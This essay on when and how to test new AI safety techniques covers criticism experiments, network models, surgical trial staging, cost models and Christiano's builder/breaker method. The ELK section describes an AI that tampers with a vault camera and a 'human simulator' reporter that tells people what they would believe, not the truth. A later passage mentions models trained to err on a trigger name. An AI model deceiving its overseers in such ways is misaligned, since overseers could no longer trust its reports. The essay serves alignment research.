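Groups told to criticise produced only about 9% more ideas than groups told not to, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They produced 29% more than groups given only the task, which chance is unlikely to explain. But this second comparison is less fair because it does not isolate the effect of criticism: the task-only groups were also not advised to say whatever came to mind.

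Nemeth and colleagues also calculated each person's total output by adding a quarter of the group's ideas to the ideas that person wrote down alone afterwards. People told to criticise scored significantly higher on this measure than people told not to. But the analysis treated members of the same group as independent data points even though they shared a group score, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

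Another LessWrong post, *criticism catalyzes analytical thinking in groups*, uses Nemeth's work to argue against the ban on criticism. The experiment supports a more modest conclusion, that inviting criticism did not reduce the number of ideas. This is still evidence against the strong form of the case for shelter, that groups produce fewer ideas when members are free to criticize what others suggest.

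This result can be reconciled with the 45% drop among students who expected evaluation. Those students faced unseen judges who would rate them without discussion, whereas the groups in Berkeley and Paris argued among equals who all had permission to disagree. Nemeth and colleagues suggest that permission makes criticism less personal, although they think it more likely that disagreement itself stimulates thought. If either explanation is right, how people criticise may matter more than how early they do it.

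Nemeth and colleagues cite their earlier finding that people think more creatively in response to someone who really disagrees than to someone playing devil's advocate. A laboratory that wants early criticism of a new monitor might therefore do better to ask a colleague who doubts it than to assign the role to a supporter.

None of these experiments closely resembles alignment research. Students spent 15 or 20 minutes on problems that needed no technical training, and the experimenters mainly counted their ideas. The count is some evidence of quality, because Diehl and Stroebe found that people who produced more ideas also tended to produce more good ones. But "good" meant that a rater considered an idea original and feasible, and nobody tested the ideas by building them. The results are therefore most relevant to the first hour of a research meeting. They provide very little evidence about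 whether to attack a prototype in its second month, since no student had to decide whether to abandon an idea after hearing an objection.

### How experts score new proposals

Decisions about research grants bear more directly on the second claim, that criticism makes people drop good ideas. Reviewers judge grant proposals before the work is done, and a low score can end a project. Earlier research found that scientists abandon between a third and a half of their rejected proposals, along with the associated lines of research, but nobody knows how many of those were worth continuing.

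Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 researchers to judge 150 short proposals on endocrine-related disease. Each researcher scored 15 randomly assigned proposals, for a total of 2,130 scores. Applicants and reviewers did not know one another's identities, and reviewers did not know who the other reviewers were.

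Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The closest reviewers scored proposals about 1.1 points lower on a ten-point scale than the most distant reviewers did. Proposals were assigned at random, so the closest experts had not simply received worse ones. Boudreau and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that experts notice more, and disproportionately notice faults. A newcomer can see what a proposal might achieve, but may not see that it depends on an unreliable measurement.

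The most novel proposals also received lower scores, by a similar amount, although a little novelty raised scores. The researchers had assigned reviewers at random but could not do the same with novelty, so they relied on statistical controls. They suspect that reviewers misjudge ideas from outside the established framework, but they could not rule out the possibility that very novel projects are worse on average and that the low scores were accurate.

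Concealing names did not remove either effect, and asking more people may not help if they share the same tendency. A laboratory that asks its leading expert on monitors about a new monitor should therefore expect a longer list of faults than a generalist would give. The expert is still worth asking, because Boudreau and colleagues found signs that experts' rankings were more meaningful than averages from larger, less expert groups, particularly among the best proposals. It is sensible to ask an expert to rank several proposals, since an expert who is equally harsh on all of them will still put them in a useful order. However, ranking does not correct for a bias against novelty, which affects some proposals more than others.

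The experiment did not test whether the proposals would have worked, so it cannot show how many good ones were rejected. It also concerns medicine, which has long-established methods and a large pool of reviewers. Reviewers in a younger field such as AI alignment may have less of an established framework to defend, but also less experience of which unusual ideas succeed.

### A model of scientists who share their results

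One reviewer's mistake does less harm if other people keep working on the idea. Zollman showed in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* how a whole community can abandon a good method when everyone reacts to the same early results.

He begins with four medical researchers who don't know that a new treatment is better than the old one. They initially put the probability that it is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two most optimistic researchers try the new treatment, while the others stick with the old one. By bad luck, both trials of the new treatment count slightly against it. Each result had a probability of 0.6 if the new treatment is worse and 0.4 if it is better.

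All four researchers hear both results and revise their estimates, which fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Now nobody thinks the new treatment is better, so nobody tries it again. Work on the old treatment gives them no information about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. The chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If the most optimistic researcher had known only about her own trial, her estimate would have been about 0.56, and she would have run another.

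The full model, which Zollman took from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, repeats this process many times:

1. The old method succeeds half the time. The new one succeeds slightly more often, but the researchers know only that its success rate is either 0.5 + φ or 0.5 − φ, where φ is a small number.
2. Each researcher starts with a random degree of belief that the new method is better.
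3. Researchers whose belief is above 0.5 use the new method for a batch of trials. The rest use the old one.
4. Researchers update their beliefs on their own results and those of the colleagues whose work they can see.
5. The process stops when nobody uses the new method, or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that it is better.

The update in step 4 follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If the new method succeeds s times in n trials, a researcher multiplies her odds that it is better by

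((0.5 + φ)/(0.5 − φ))^(2s − n).

More successes than failures raise the odds, and more failures than successes lower them.

Zollman compared several patterns of communication, running the simulation 10,000 times for each. In a cycle, researchers sit in a ring and see only their two neighbours' results. In a complete network, everyone sees all the results. A wheel is a ring in which one researcher is in contact with all the others. The cycle found the better method most often and the complete network least often, but the complete network was much faster when it succeeded. Zollman then tested every possible network of three to six researchers and found the same general trade-off between speed and reliability.

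The complete network fails more often because one run of bad luck can discourage everyone at once. In a sparse network, it discourages only a few neighbours, and the others keep testing long enough to get better evidence.

Every researcher in the model who favours the new method tests it in every round and takes her own failures into account, so the result doesn't support keeping critics away from a young technique. It sometimes helps that the other researchers do not all hear about those failures immediately.

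### When sharing less does not help

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reran Zollman's simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman had made the problem extremely hard by setting the success rates at 50% for the old method and 50.1% for the new one. Even 1,000 trials of the new method produce fewer than 500 successes about 46% of the time, which makes the better method look worse.

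If the new method succeeds 51% of the time, only about 25% of such batches are misleading, and at 53% fewer than 3% are. The benefit of limited communication shrinks accordingly. Rosenstock and colleagues found that, for six researchers running 1,000 trials each per round, the cycle's advantage was only about 2% at a success rate of 51% and effectively zero at 53% and above.

The benefit of limited communication also shrinks in larger communities, while the delay grows. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the cycle always found the better method, compared with 99.12% of the time for the complete network. But the cycle took an average of 1,977 rounds to reach agreement, compared with 20 for the complete network. Limited communication therefore helps mainly when there are few researchers, little data and a small difference between the methods.

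Other changes to the model can reverse the result. Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman simulated researchers who sometimes try the method they think is worse, and found that those who do this often do better when they share everything. Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner added biased researchers who only want to win others over to their view, and more communication was again better. Their version may be closer to research on safety techniques, because the people who report a technique's results often built it and want it to succeed.

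Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that no community has good reason to restrict communication on the basis of these models. A community would have to know whether its problem was hard enough, which depends on how much better the new method is, the very thing it is trying to find out. They put more trust in the finding, which holds across the models, that communities do better if their members disagree for a while about which method is best. Adding researchers, running more trials, and testing a method despite doubts about it are also better ways to avoid a premature verdict than restricting communication.

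### One test or several

The number of tests affects the risk of losing a good method. Suppose the old method succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 60%, and a research group drops the new method if it succeeds four times or fewer in ten trials. The group will drop the better method about 17% of the time, and if everybody acts on that single test, the whole community will lose it.

Suppose that five groups each run ten trials and act only on their own results. The chance that all five drop the method is 0.17 to the fifth power, or about 0.01%, so at least one group will almost certainly continue.

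This leniency also protects bad methods. If the new method's true success rate is only 40%, it will still succeed at least five times in about 37% of ten-trial tests, and the chance that at least one of five groups keeps it is about 90%. The groups could instead pool their 50 trials and drop the method if it succeeds fewer than 25 times.

| Procedure | Chance of losing the better method (60%) | Chance of keeping the worse method (40%) |
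|---|---|---|
| One test of ten trials | 17% | 37% |
| Five separate tests, with work ending only if all five fail | 0.01% | 90% |
| One pooled test of 50 trials | 6% | 10% |

The best procedure depends on the decision. Five separate tests suit a community deciding whether anyone should keep pursuing the method, since a mistake would waste some work by one or two groups. They would be a very poor basis for deciding to rely on the method, because a bad method needs only one lucky result to survive. The pooled test is better for that purpose, although a 10% chance of accepting a worse method would still be far too high for a safeguard that prevents serious harm. The groups can use both procedures on the same data by publishing all their results and letting each group decide for itself whether to continue.

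The 0.01% figure also assumes that the five tests are independent. That is reasonable if five teams each build their own version of the idea, because one team's programming error will not usually appear in the others' code. But if all five teams attack the same prototype, a single bug could make it fail every test.

Attacks also differ from the trials in these models, where a failure may be bad luck, as when a doctor's patient does not recover. An attacker who gets past a filter has found an input that may work again, and repeating the attack on the same filter will not show that the first result was a fluke. To learn whether the idea behind the filter is sound, researchers have to build a better version and attack that.

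## Choosing when the first serious test should come

A laboratory deciding when to run adversarial tests on a new technique has to weigh the cost of testing, the risk of rejecting a sound idea, and how soon people will start to rely on the result. Medical researchers have faced a similar decision for decades. A new operation can look bad while its inventors are still learning to perform it, and it can spread through hospitals before anyone has tested it properly.

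### Buxton's law and Collingridge's dilemma

Health researchers call this problem Buxton's law, after the economist Martin Buxton. *The challenges faced in the design, conduct and analysis of surgical randomised controlled trials* (Cook, 2009) states the law as "It is always too early [for rigorous evaluation] until suddenly it's too late".

Early trials of surgery mislead because operations change and surgeons improve. When a randomised trial of two operations for stomach cancer found more complications with the newer one, critics replied that the surgeons were still learning it. *Surgical trial design for incorporating the effects of learning* (Corrigan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) reports that many commentators also think a trial conducted while an operation is still being developed soon becomes obsolete.

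Late trials fail for a different reason, which is that doctors have already made up their minds. A randomised trial needs doctors who are unsure which treatment is better (equipoise) and patients who are willing to be assigned a treatment at random. Keyhole removal of the gall bladder spread so fast that much of the profession was convinced of its worth before the trials began. Mowatt, Bower and colleagues (1997), in *When and how to assess fast-changing technologies*, report that one proposed trial never went ahead, on the argument that doctors who prefer one treatment are ethically obliged to provide it. Doctors can also lose interest in a new operation before anyone tests it, and Corrigan and colleagues note that they may be wrong to do so.

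There may be no good time for a trial between too early and too late. A large trial needs many surgeons, so it can't start until the operation has begun to spread. Mowatt and colleagues add that doctors can usually tell only in retrospect when they became skilled enough for a fair trial, and by then they may no longer agree to one.

David Collingridge described a broader version of the problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. People cannot easily predict a technology's effects until it is in wide use, but by then it is hard to change because so much else depends on it. Buxton's law is mainly about finding out whether something works, while Collingridge's dilemma is also about whether people can still act on what they learn.

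For safety techniques, the second difficulty is usually more serious. A red team needs neither equipoise nor volunteers, and it can attack a filter with a million users at least as easily as a prototype. By the time a filter has that many users, however, the product team may have promised customers features that are safe only if it works. The laboratory can still learn that the filter fails, but withdrawing it is now much harder.

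### How medicine stages its tests

Drug developers test new drugs in phases. Phase I is the first use in humans, usually in healthy volunteers and without a comparison group. Phase II continues the testing, sometimes with random allocation. In phase III, researchers compare the drug with the standard treatment, and in phase IV they monitor it after it goes on sale.

Phased testing works well for drugs partly because the drug stays the same from one phase to the next. A surgical operation, however, changes as surgeons gain experience with it. A safety technique is more like an operation, because its builders keep rewriting it.

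Strict testing can also discourage useful work. Mowatt and colleagues argue that drug regulation led companies to neglect treatments that were hard to evaluate in conventional trials, and that the United States passed the Orphan Drug Act in 1983 to encourage development of some of these. If a laboratory funded only techniques that survive one standard attack, it might similarly neglect interpretability tools, which the attack was not designed to measure.

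Surgeons and researchers who met at Balliol College, Oxford, between 2007 and 2009 designed IDEAL, a staged pathway for evaluating new operations. The name stands for idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. The table follows the updated version in *No Surgical Innovation Without Evaluation* (Hirst, Philippou and colleagues, 2019).

| Stage | Main question | Usual scale | What surgeons must show to move on |
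|---|---|---|---|
| Before IDEAL | Does it work as intended in the laboratory? | No patients treated | They have done every feasible study likely to reveal avoidable risks to the first patient |
| 1. Idea | What is the new treatment, and why does anyone need it? | One or a few patients | It is technically possible, seems safe and might help |
| 2a. Development | Is it stable enough for others to copy? | A few tens of patients, often in one hospital | They have finished making deliberate changes, and other hospitals can perform it |
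| 2b. Exploration | Could anything prevent a successful randomised trial? | Often more than 100 patients, in several hospitals | Surgeons agree on the procedure, the patients, the comparison and the main outcome, and will accept random allocation |
| 3. Assessment | How does it compare with current practice? | Many patients and hospitals | They have valid evidence of its relative effectiveness and know what to monitor |
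| 4. Long-term study | Do rare or late harms appear, or does its use change? | Patients on a register | There is no later stage |

Hirst and colleagues want the decisive trial in stage 3 to take place soon after the procedure stabilises and before it is widely used. They also want the operation scrutinised in the earlier stages. In stage 1, surgeons should disclose every adverse event, and they strongly recommend registering all first uses in humans, including failures, so that nobody repeats them. In stage 2a, surgeons should report every patient's results in order and explain when and why they changed the technique. One two-surgeon team did this for robot-assisted removal of the oesophagus, listing blood loss, operating time and complications for each patient.

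An exploratory study can also show what the decisive test should measure. In one such study, 20 hospitals followed women who had chosen one of three treatments for fibroids, which are growths in the womb. Complications and short-term recovery differed so much between treatments that they could not be the main outcomes of a randomised trial, because nobody would have been uncertain about which treatment did better on them. Quality of life after six months was so similar that a trial measuring it would have needed an enormous number of patients. It was still worth testing whether the fibroids returned.

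Surgical researchers disagree about who should operate in the decisive trial. A trial with only expert surgeons shows what the operation can achieve, but less experienced surgeons will operate on many patients. Corrigan and colleagues describe a hypothetical operation that is worse than the standard one when beginners perform it but better when experts do, so the average result depends on who takes part. Similarly, an AI monitor could do better than the standard one when its builders tune it by hand, but worse when an ordinary product team installs it with the default settings.

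### How far to trust the surgical model

The updated IDEAL recommendations come from a consensus process with 56 participants, not from evidence that surgeons who follow them make fewer mistakes. Hirst and colleagues acknowledge that experience of planned use is limited. *Examining the application of the IDEAL framework in the reporting and evaluation of innovative invasive procedures* notes that surgeons have not applied the framework widely and do not always use it appropriately.

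A staged approach can be difficult to apply because users have to decide which stage they are in. *Identifying and reporting modifications to surgical innovation*, a review of 104 studies, found 22 that spanned several stages and nine that named none. One study that its authors placed in stage 1 involved 37 patients. Hirst and colleagues say that researchers still need better methods for deciding when stage 2a is over. If builders of safety techniques decide for themselves when their work is "stable", they can postpone a hard test indefinitely. A date or spending limit agreed in advance is a cruder way to decide when to test, but it makes the test harder to put off.

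Some researchers would not wait for stability. Thomas Chalmers, an early advocate of randomised trials, argued for randomising from the first patient, so that everyone has a fair chance of receiving the better treatment. "Tracker trials" would make this practical by letting the treatments change during one continuous study and tracking the changes in the analysis. Cook reported in 2009 that nobody had yet run a complete one.

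Mowatt and colleagues studied the histories of six medical applications to find the best time to start assessment, but could not identify one. They recommended starting early and repeating the assessment. Repeating it should be easier with software than with surgery, because a red team can attack a new version without recruiting hundreds of patients, although it may have to redesign the attack.

### An illustrative model

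A simple calculation shows when an early test is worth its price. All the numbers are invented.

A lab has an idea that is sound with probability 0.2. A sound idea is worth 100, an unsound one is worth nothing, and development costs 10 either way. If the lab develops the idea without testing it, the expected value is 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10.

The laboratory could instead test a prototype at a cost of 1 and drop the idea if it fails. The test rejects 80% of unsound ideas, but it also wrongly rejects a share *a* of sound ones. The expected value then has three parts:

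- Sound ideas that pass contribute 0.2(1 − a) × (100 − 10), or 18(1 − a).
- Unsound ideas that pass waste 0.8 × 0.2 × 10, or 1.6.
- The test costs 1.

Testing first is therefore worth 18(1 − a) − 2.6, which exceeds the 10 expected from skipping the test only when *a* is below 0.30. Losing a sound idea forfeits 90, while catching an unsound one saves only 10. If the prototype is so crude that the test would break half of all sound ideas, the laboratory is therefore better off skipping the test, even though it would catch four out of five unsound ones.

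The answer changes if people use whatever the laboratory develops and each unsound technique in use causes a loss of 50. Developing without a test is then worth −30, and testing first is worth 18(1 − a) − 10.6. Testing first is better at any value of *a*, but if *a* is above about 0.41, it also has a negative expected value, and the laboratory should drop the idea.

| Assumptions | Develop without testing | Test first, drop if it fails | Testing first is the best choice while *a* is below |
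|---|---|---|---|
| Development costs 10 | 10 | 18(1 − a) − 2.6 | 0.30 |
| Development costs 15 | 5 | 17(1 − a) − 3.4 | 0.51 |
| Development costs 10, and each unsound technique in use loses 50 | −30 | 18(1 − a) − 10.6 | 0.41 |

### What moves the date

The same reasoning works for other numbers. Let p be the probability that the idea is sound, V its value if sound, c the cost of development, t the cost of the test, r the share of unsound ideas the test rejects, and L the loss from using an unsound technique. Testing first is better than not testing when

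(1 − p) × r × (c + L) > t + a × p × (V − c).

The left side is what the laboratory saves by stopping unsound ideas. The right side is what it spends on the test plus the value of the sound ideas it loses.

The case for an early test is stronger when development is expensive. When the cost of development rises from 10 to 15, the tolerable rate of false rejection rises from 0.30 to about 0.51. Only future spending counts, so a good time to test is just before a large new commitment, such as moving a filter from a small research model to the laboratory's largest one.

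A test that takes a lot of effort should come later, or after one that takes less. If the test in the first example took 4 units of effort instead of 1, it would be worth running only while *a* was below about 0.13. An hour of argument from a sceptical colleague is therefore worthwhile much sooner than a month of work by an outside red team.

The main reason to wait is that the false-rejection rate should fall as the builders remove ordinary bugs. In the earlier example of ten monitors, the month-two attack broke three of the four good designs, so *a* was 0.75. With that rate and no loss from use, testing first would be worth only 1.9, compared with 10 for development without a test. Waiting is useful only if the builders improve the prototype in the meantime.

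The first serious test needs to finish before the laboratory starts relying on the technique. Suppose the laboratory can run a better test after development, which costs 2 and rejects 95% of unsound techniques and 5% of sound ones. If nobody uses the technique before this test, developing it is worth 5 instead of −30, even with the possible loss of 50. Adding an early test would still be worthwhile as long as *a* was below about 0.50. But the later test doesn't give this protection if the laboratory starts relying on the technique before the result arrives, as it did with the ten monitors.

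### Advice or veto

So far the early test has worked as a veto, because the laboratory drops whatever fails. Medicine also uses early tests as advice. In *Defining early health technology assessment*, Goodman quotes a working group that defines early assessment as work to inform decisions about later development, research or investment. *Introduction of early health technology assessment for innovators, clinicians, and funders* (Wiwatpanit, Teerawattananon and Wang, 2026) contrasts this with traditional assessment, which comes too late to help developers much if an insurer or health service refuses to pay.

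Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the health service on treatments, has a rapid early review of this kind. *NICE's early value assessment*, a commentary by an outside group that carries out these reviews, says the reviews can identify strong candidates and weed out weak ones but are unsuitable for borderline cases. The same limit is sensible for an early attack. Even a rough test can distinguish a monitor that catches almost nothing from one that catches almost everything.

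The test does less harm when the laboratory treats the result as advice rather than a veto. Take the first example, with no loss from use, and suppose that *a* is 0.5. Used as a veto, the test lowers the expected value from 10 to 6.4. Out of 100 ideas, 74 would fail, and 10 of those would be sound, so a failed idea still has a 13.5% chance of being sound. Development costs 10 and has an expected return of 13.5, so the laboratory should continue despite the failure. It then loses only the 1 it spent on the test.

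The laboratory can do better by repairing each failed prototype and testing it again. Suppose this costs 2 per prototype, and the second test rejects 80% of the remaining unsound ideas but only 20% of the sound ones. The whole procedure is then worth 12.84 − 4*a*, or 10.84 when *a* is 0.5. Early testing is now worthwhile while *a* is below 0.71, compared with 0.30 when one failure was final. This assumes that the second test does not repeat the first one's mistakes, which is optimistic if the same people run the same attack.

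Allowing a repair and retest is more dangerous when a pass leads directly to use. With the loss of 50 restored and *a* still at 0.5, it lowers the expected value from −1.6 to about −3.6, because more unsound techniques get through. A laboratory can avoid this by using early tests only as advice on whether to keep developing a technique, and blocking deployment until the technique passes a harder test. The builders of a prototype that broke in an early test would get a list of faults and permission to continue.

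### What the model leaves out

Nobody knows the real value of *a*. The experiments and simulations on early criticism did not measure it for safety techniques, and a laboratory cannot measure its own rate if it drops every idea that fails. It could get a rough estimate by continuing to develop a few failed ideas and counting how many eventually work. The model also assumes that every idea is either sound or worthless, but a mediocre filter may be useful as one layer among several.

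Authors become more attached to a technique the longer they work on it, and colleagues who have built products around it may resist bad news. The model assumes that everyone acts on the test results. If the laboratory ignored half of the failures in the test before use, the value of developing the technique and testing it late would fall from 5 to −13.5. In surgery, early adoption can also prevent further research. *A method for addressing research gaps in HTA* calls early adoption a "research killer" because interest in collecting more evidence declines once a technology has entered clinical practice. A somewhat unfair early test may therefore be worth more than a fair late test whose result nobody will accept.

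Short timelines give reasons both to postpone the first serious test and to run it early. If a month of testing creates a 5% chance that a sound technique will arrive too late to be useful, the delay lowers the expected value by up to 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 = 1, as much as the test itself does. If a laboratory wrongly drops an idea, the field is also less likely to have decades to revive it, as geologists had with continental drift. But a laboratory in a hurry will start relying on its techniques sooner, so if it postpones a test until the method is mature, the test may not happen before deployment.

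## Testing a proposal on paper before anything is built

The easiest way to test a proposed safety technique is to argue that it could fail in a particular way. The builder then either shows that the failure could not happen or changes the proposal. This method produces no measurements, and the result depends on the judgment of the people arguing.

### Christiano's method

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment, set out a systematic way to do this in *My research methodology* (2021). He wants to avoid what he calls egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. His method has roughly five steps:

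1. Propose a training algorithm, which can be vague at first.
2. Look for any plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned AI, or in which it is too costly to compete with ordinary training.
3. If no story comes to mind, add detail to the algorithm, because a specific proposal is easier to attack.
4. If there is a story, add detail to that too, and drop it if it turns out to contradict itself or known facts.
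5. If the story survives, repair or replace the algorithm and start again.

The work can end well with a precise algorithm that researchers still cannot break on paper, which they should then build. It can also end well if they find that their failure stories have enough in common to explain why the problem might have no solution.

A failure story only has to be plausible, not likely. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked Christiano how compelling a story had to be to send him back to looking for algorithms. Christiano replied that he treats a story as "plausible until proven implausible". This standard makes it easy to criticize an algorithm but very hard to design one that withstands criticism.

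Step 4 gives the builder some protection. Christiano considered a proposal to search for models of the world that people can understand and that predict events as well as an AI's own model does. He imagined an AI that predicted everything by simulating atoms, so its model didn't need human concepts. He then realized this was impossible, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. But he kept the objection, because the same problem arose in a less extreme case where the AI used concepts unfamiliar to people.

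He works this way mainly because it is faster. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice. He can also use simple, extreme cases, since the algorithm is supposed to work in those too. If an algorithm works no matter what neural networks learn, its designers do not need to predict what future AI will look like.

Christiano was less sure that such an algorithm exists. He put the chance of finding a strategy he could not break on paper at 25–50%, and called feasibility one of his biggest concerns. He also thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights would come and only empirical work would matter, so he wanted theoretical and empirical work to proceed in parallel. The Alignment Research Center also acknowledges that the method may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models.

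He also did not think that an algorithm would be safe to use just because it had survived testing on paper. He expected the later practical work to be orders of magnitude larger than the theoretical work. Before deploying an algorithm whose failure would be catastrophic, he would want to run it on red-team inputs and change its training in the most damaging ways that his safety argument allowed.

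### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) presents the method as a game between a builder, who proposes a training strategy, and a breaker, who looks for a case where it fails. It applies the method to the problem of getting an AI to tell people what it knows when they cannot check for themselves.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that runs a vault containing a diamond. Its predictor takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI then searches for actions that lead to footage people like. Some of these plans may involve tampering with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, but people who watch the footage see nothing wrong.

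The builder's baseline strategy is to add a "reporter", a part of the network that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on simple cases where they are confident of the answer. The builder hopes it will then answer honestly in cases that people cannot understand.

The breaker describes two reporters that this training could produce. The first, a direct translator, puts what the predictor represents into human terms. The second, a human simulator, works out what a person would believe after watching the footage. Let T(x) and H(x) be their answers in case x, and y(x) the answer that people give in training. If people label every training case correctly,

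T(x) = H(x) = y(x) for every x in the training set.

Both reporters therefore get a perfect score. In a new case where the tampering would fool a person, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is still there. Nothing in the proposal rules out that training would produce the human simulator, though the argument does not show that it would.

The breaker must also follow rules. A counterexample counts only if the model understands the question, gives a clearly wrong answer and knows that the answer is wrong. The breaker can leave details out, but must be able to supply them if the builder asks. Here, the breaker assumes that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by probabilities. Christiano and colleagues concede that real networks are messier, but see no reason why a method that works for messy networks should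 fail in this simple case.

The builder's first repair is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then answer the training questions truthfully. Suppose the camera software has a hundred vulnerabilities that a person could think of, and the operator uses number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 concludes that the camera is working. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

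The breaker replies with a better human simulator that checks for all hundred vulnerabilities. It detects every attack a human operator could devise, so it again does as well in training as the direct translator. But it fails when the AI uses an attack based on physics that no human understands, which is when people most need an honest answer.

Christiano and colleagues considered several more repairs, including AI assistants that extend human knowledge and penalties for complicated reporters, and found a counterexample to each, though some were weaker than others. For example, one repair penalises slow reporters, because a direct translator can reuse the predictor's work while a human simulator has to reason from the footage again. The breaker could only reply that the training cases might be too easy for this to matter. The builder might be able to find harder cases, and Christiano and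 colleagues left the idea open for further research.

### The programme since 2021

In the report, ARC was optimistic that it would make significant progress by the end of 2022, either towards a solution or towards a clear understanding of why the problem is hard. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still does not have a solution. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano returned to the vault example with a new approach that tries to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account by an ARC researcher, reports that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that the work has mostly been set aside for now.

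The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now concentrates on estimating how a network will behave from its weights, the numbers it learns in training, without relying on sample inputs. If this worked for large models, developers could estimate the risk of a catastrophic failure that had never appeared in testing. So far, ARC has an algorithm that beats random sampling, on average, for a simple type of network with random weights. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) also describes experiments on language models with one to four layers. ARC has since launched a public contest, with a measurable task, to improve its algorithms for random networks.

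Christiano rejoined ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. In a comment, he said that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard. But he thinks the current plan is specific enough that, if it fails, ARC has a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. He also thinks that in 2016 he underrated scientific understanding relative to new methods, and that scientific understanding should now make up the large majority of alignment work.

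Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) studied the problem experimentally in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then used probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, to look for the correct answers. On a standard measure of how well a score separates true from false, the best probe recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train it.

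That experiment shows that the right answer can still be recovered from a model that gives a wrong one, but it does not refute the breaker, who was describing AI with concepts that people lack. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) likewise found that probes can generalise reasonably well with limited supervision. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead trains a model under evaluators of varying quality, in the hope that the model will then behave as an ideal evaluator would want.

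*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally states the problem and derives impossibility results, which is close to Christiano's second good ending. However, these results apply only where their assumptions hold, and the paper still includes a request for experimenters to propose solutions for advanced systems.

The paper stage gave later researchers a precise account of what could go wrong, and they still use its distinction between the two reporters. It did not give ARC an algorithm to build. It also did not settle whether ARC was wrong to reject the baseline, which might work on the networks that developers actually train. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged this possibility and said that nobody had thoroughly explored even some of the simplest approaches.

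### Turner's objection and Demski's reply

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, defended the game in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. He regards it as cooperative because both players want a plan that works. The builder is mainly responsible for preventing the rejection of a plan that works, and the breaker for preventing the acceptance of one that doesn't.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the game pushes people away from promising ideas too soon. The breaker names a speculative danger, the builder designs around it, and the breaker names another. After several rounds, the two may be exploring what Turner called a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space" and may have lost touch with the real problem.

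Turner's example was a network that first learns by imitation and then receives a reward whenever it approaches a diamond. The network might come to value diamonds, or whatever its training process rewards. A breaker would point to the second possibility, and Turner thought people often concluded from such arguments that basic reinforcement learning could not work. He would rather ask which training conditions lead to which result. Researchers could look inside the network for the concepts that guide its early decisions, then see which ones the rewards strengthen.

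Demski replied that the game already allows this. If a counterexample depends on a testable assumption, the builder's next move can be to test it. The builder can also argue that a counterexample is too improbable to matter. Suppose a builder claims that at least one of several coins will land heads, and the breaker answers that they might all land tails. With ten coins, the probability of this is about 0.1%, which may be too high for a safety argument. With a billion coins, it is small enough for the builder to ignore.

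Turner partly conceded, saying that he had been criticising the game as he remembered people playing it, not the ideal version. Demski's reply shows that the rules do not require anyone to drop an untested idea, but not that researchers follow those rules. Turner's evidence that they don't was his own experience.

Turner's objection applies more strongly to Christiano's original version than to Demski's. In a search for a worst-case solution, an improbable counterexample is enough to reject a proposal, even if an experiment would probably favour the builder. This standard makes sense for someone who wants an algorithm that works whatever networks learn, but a laboratory would be mistaken to use it to decide which techniques deserve any work at all.

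Demski also argued that an improbable counterexample may be a sign that there are many others. If a plan could fail in 30 independent ways, each with a 2% probability, the chance of at least one failure is about 45%. A builder who dismisses each counterexample separately because it is unlikely will miss this combined risk.

Their remaining disagreement was about how much today's experiments can show. Demski admitted to a bias against such empirical tests, because he did not see how to generalise with much confidence from current systems to highly capable ones. To see why this matters, suppose a counterexample leaves a proposal with a 50% chance of working. The proposal would cost 40 to develop and be worth 100 if it worked.

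| What the laboratory does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Drops the proposal because of the counterexample | 0 |
| Develops it without an experiment | 0.5 × 100 − 40 = 10 |
| Runs an experiment costing 3 that always gives the right answer, and develops the proposal if it passes | 0.5 × (100 − 40) − 3 = 27 |
| Runs the same experiment, but the result is right about future systems only 60% of the time | 0.5 × (0.6 × 100 − 40) − 3 = 7 |

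Turner is right if the experiment is reliable; otherwise, Demski's caution is justified. With these numbers, the experiment is worth running only if it gives the right result more than 66% of the time. Dropping the proposal immediately is the worst choice in the table, but it would be the best if development cost much more or success were much less likely.

### Ideas that nobody can guarantee

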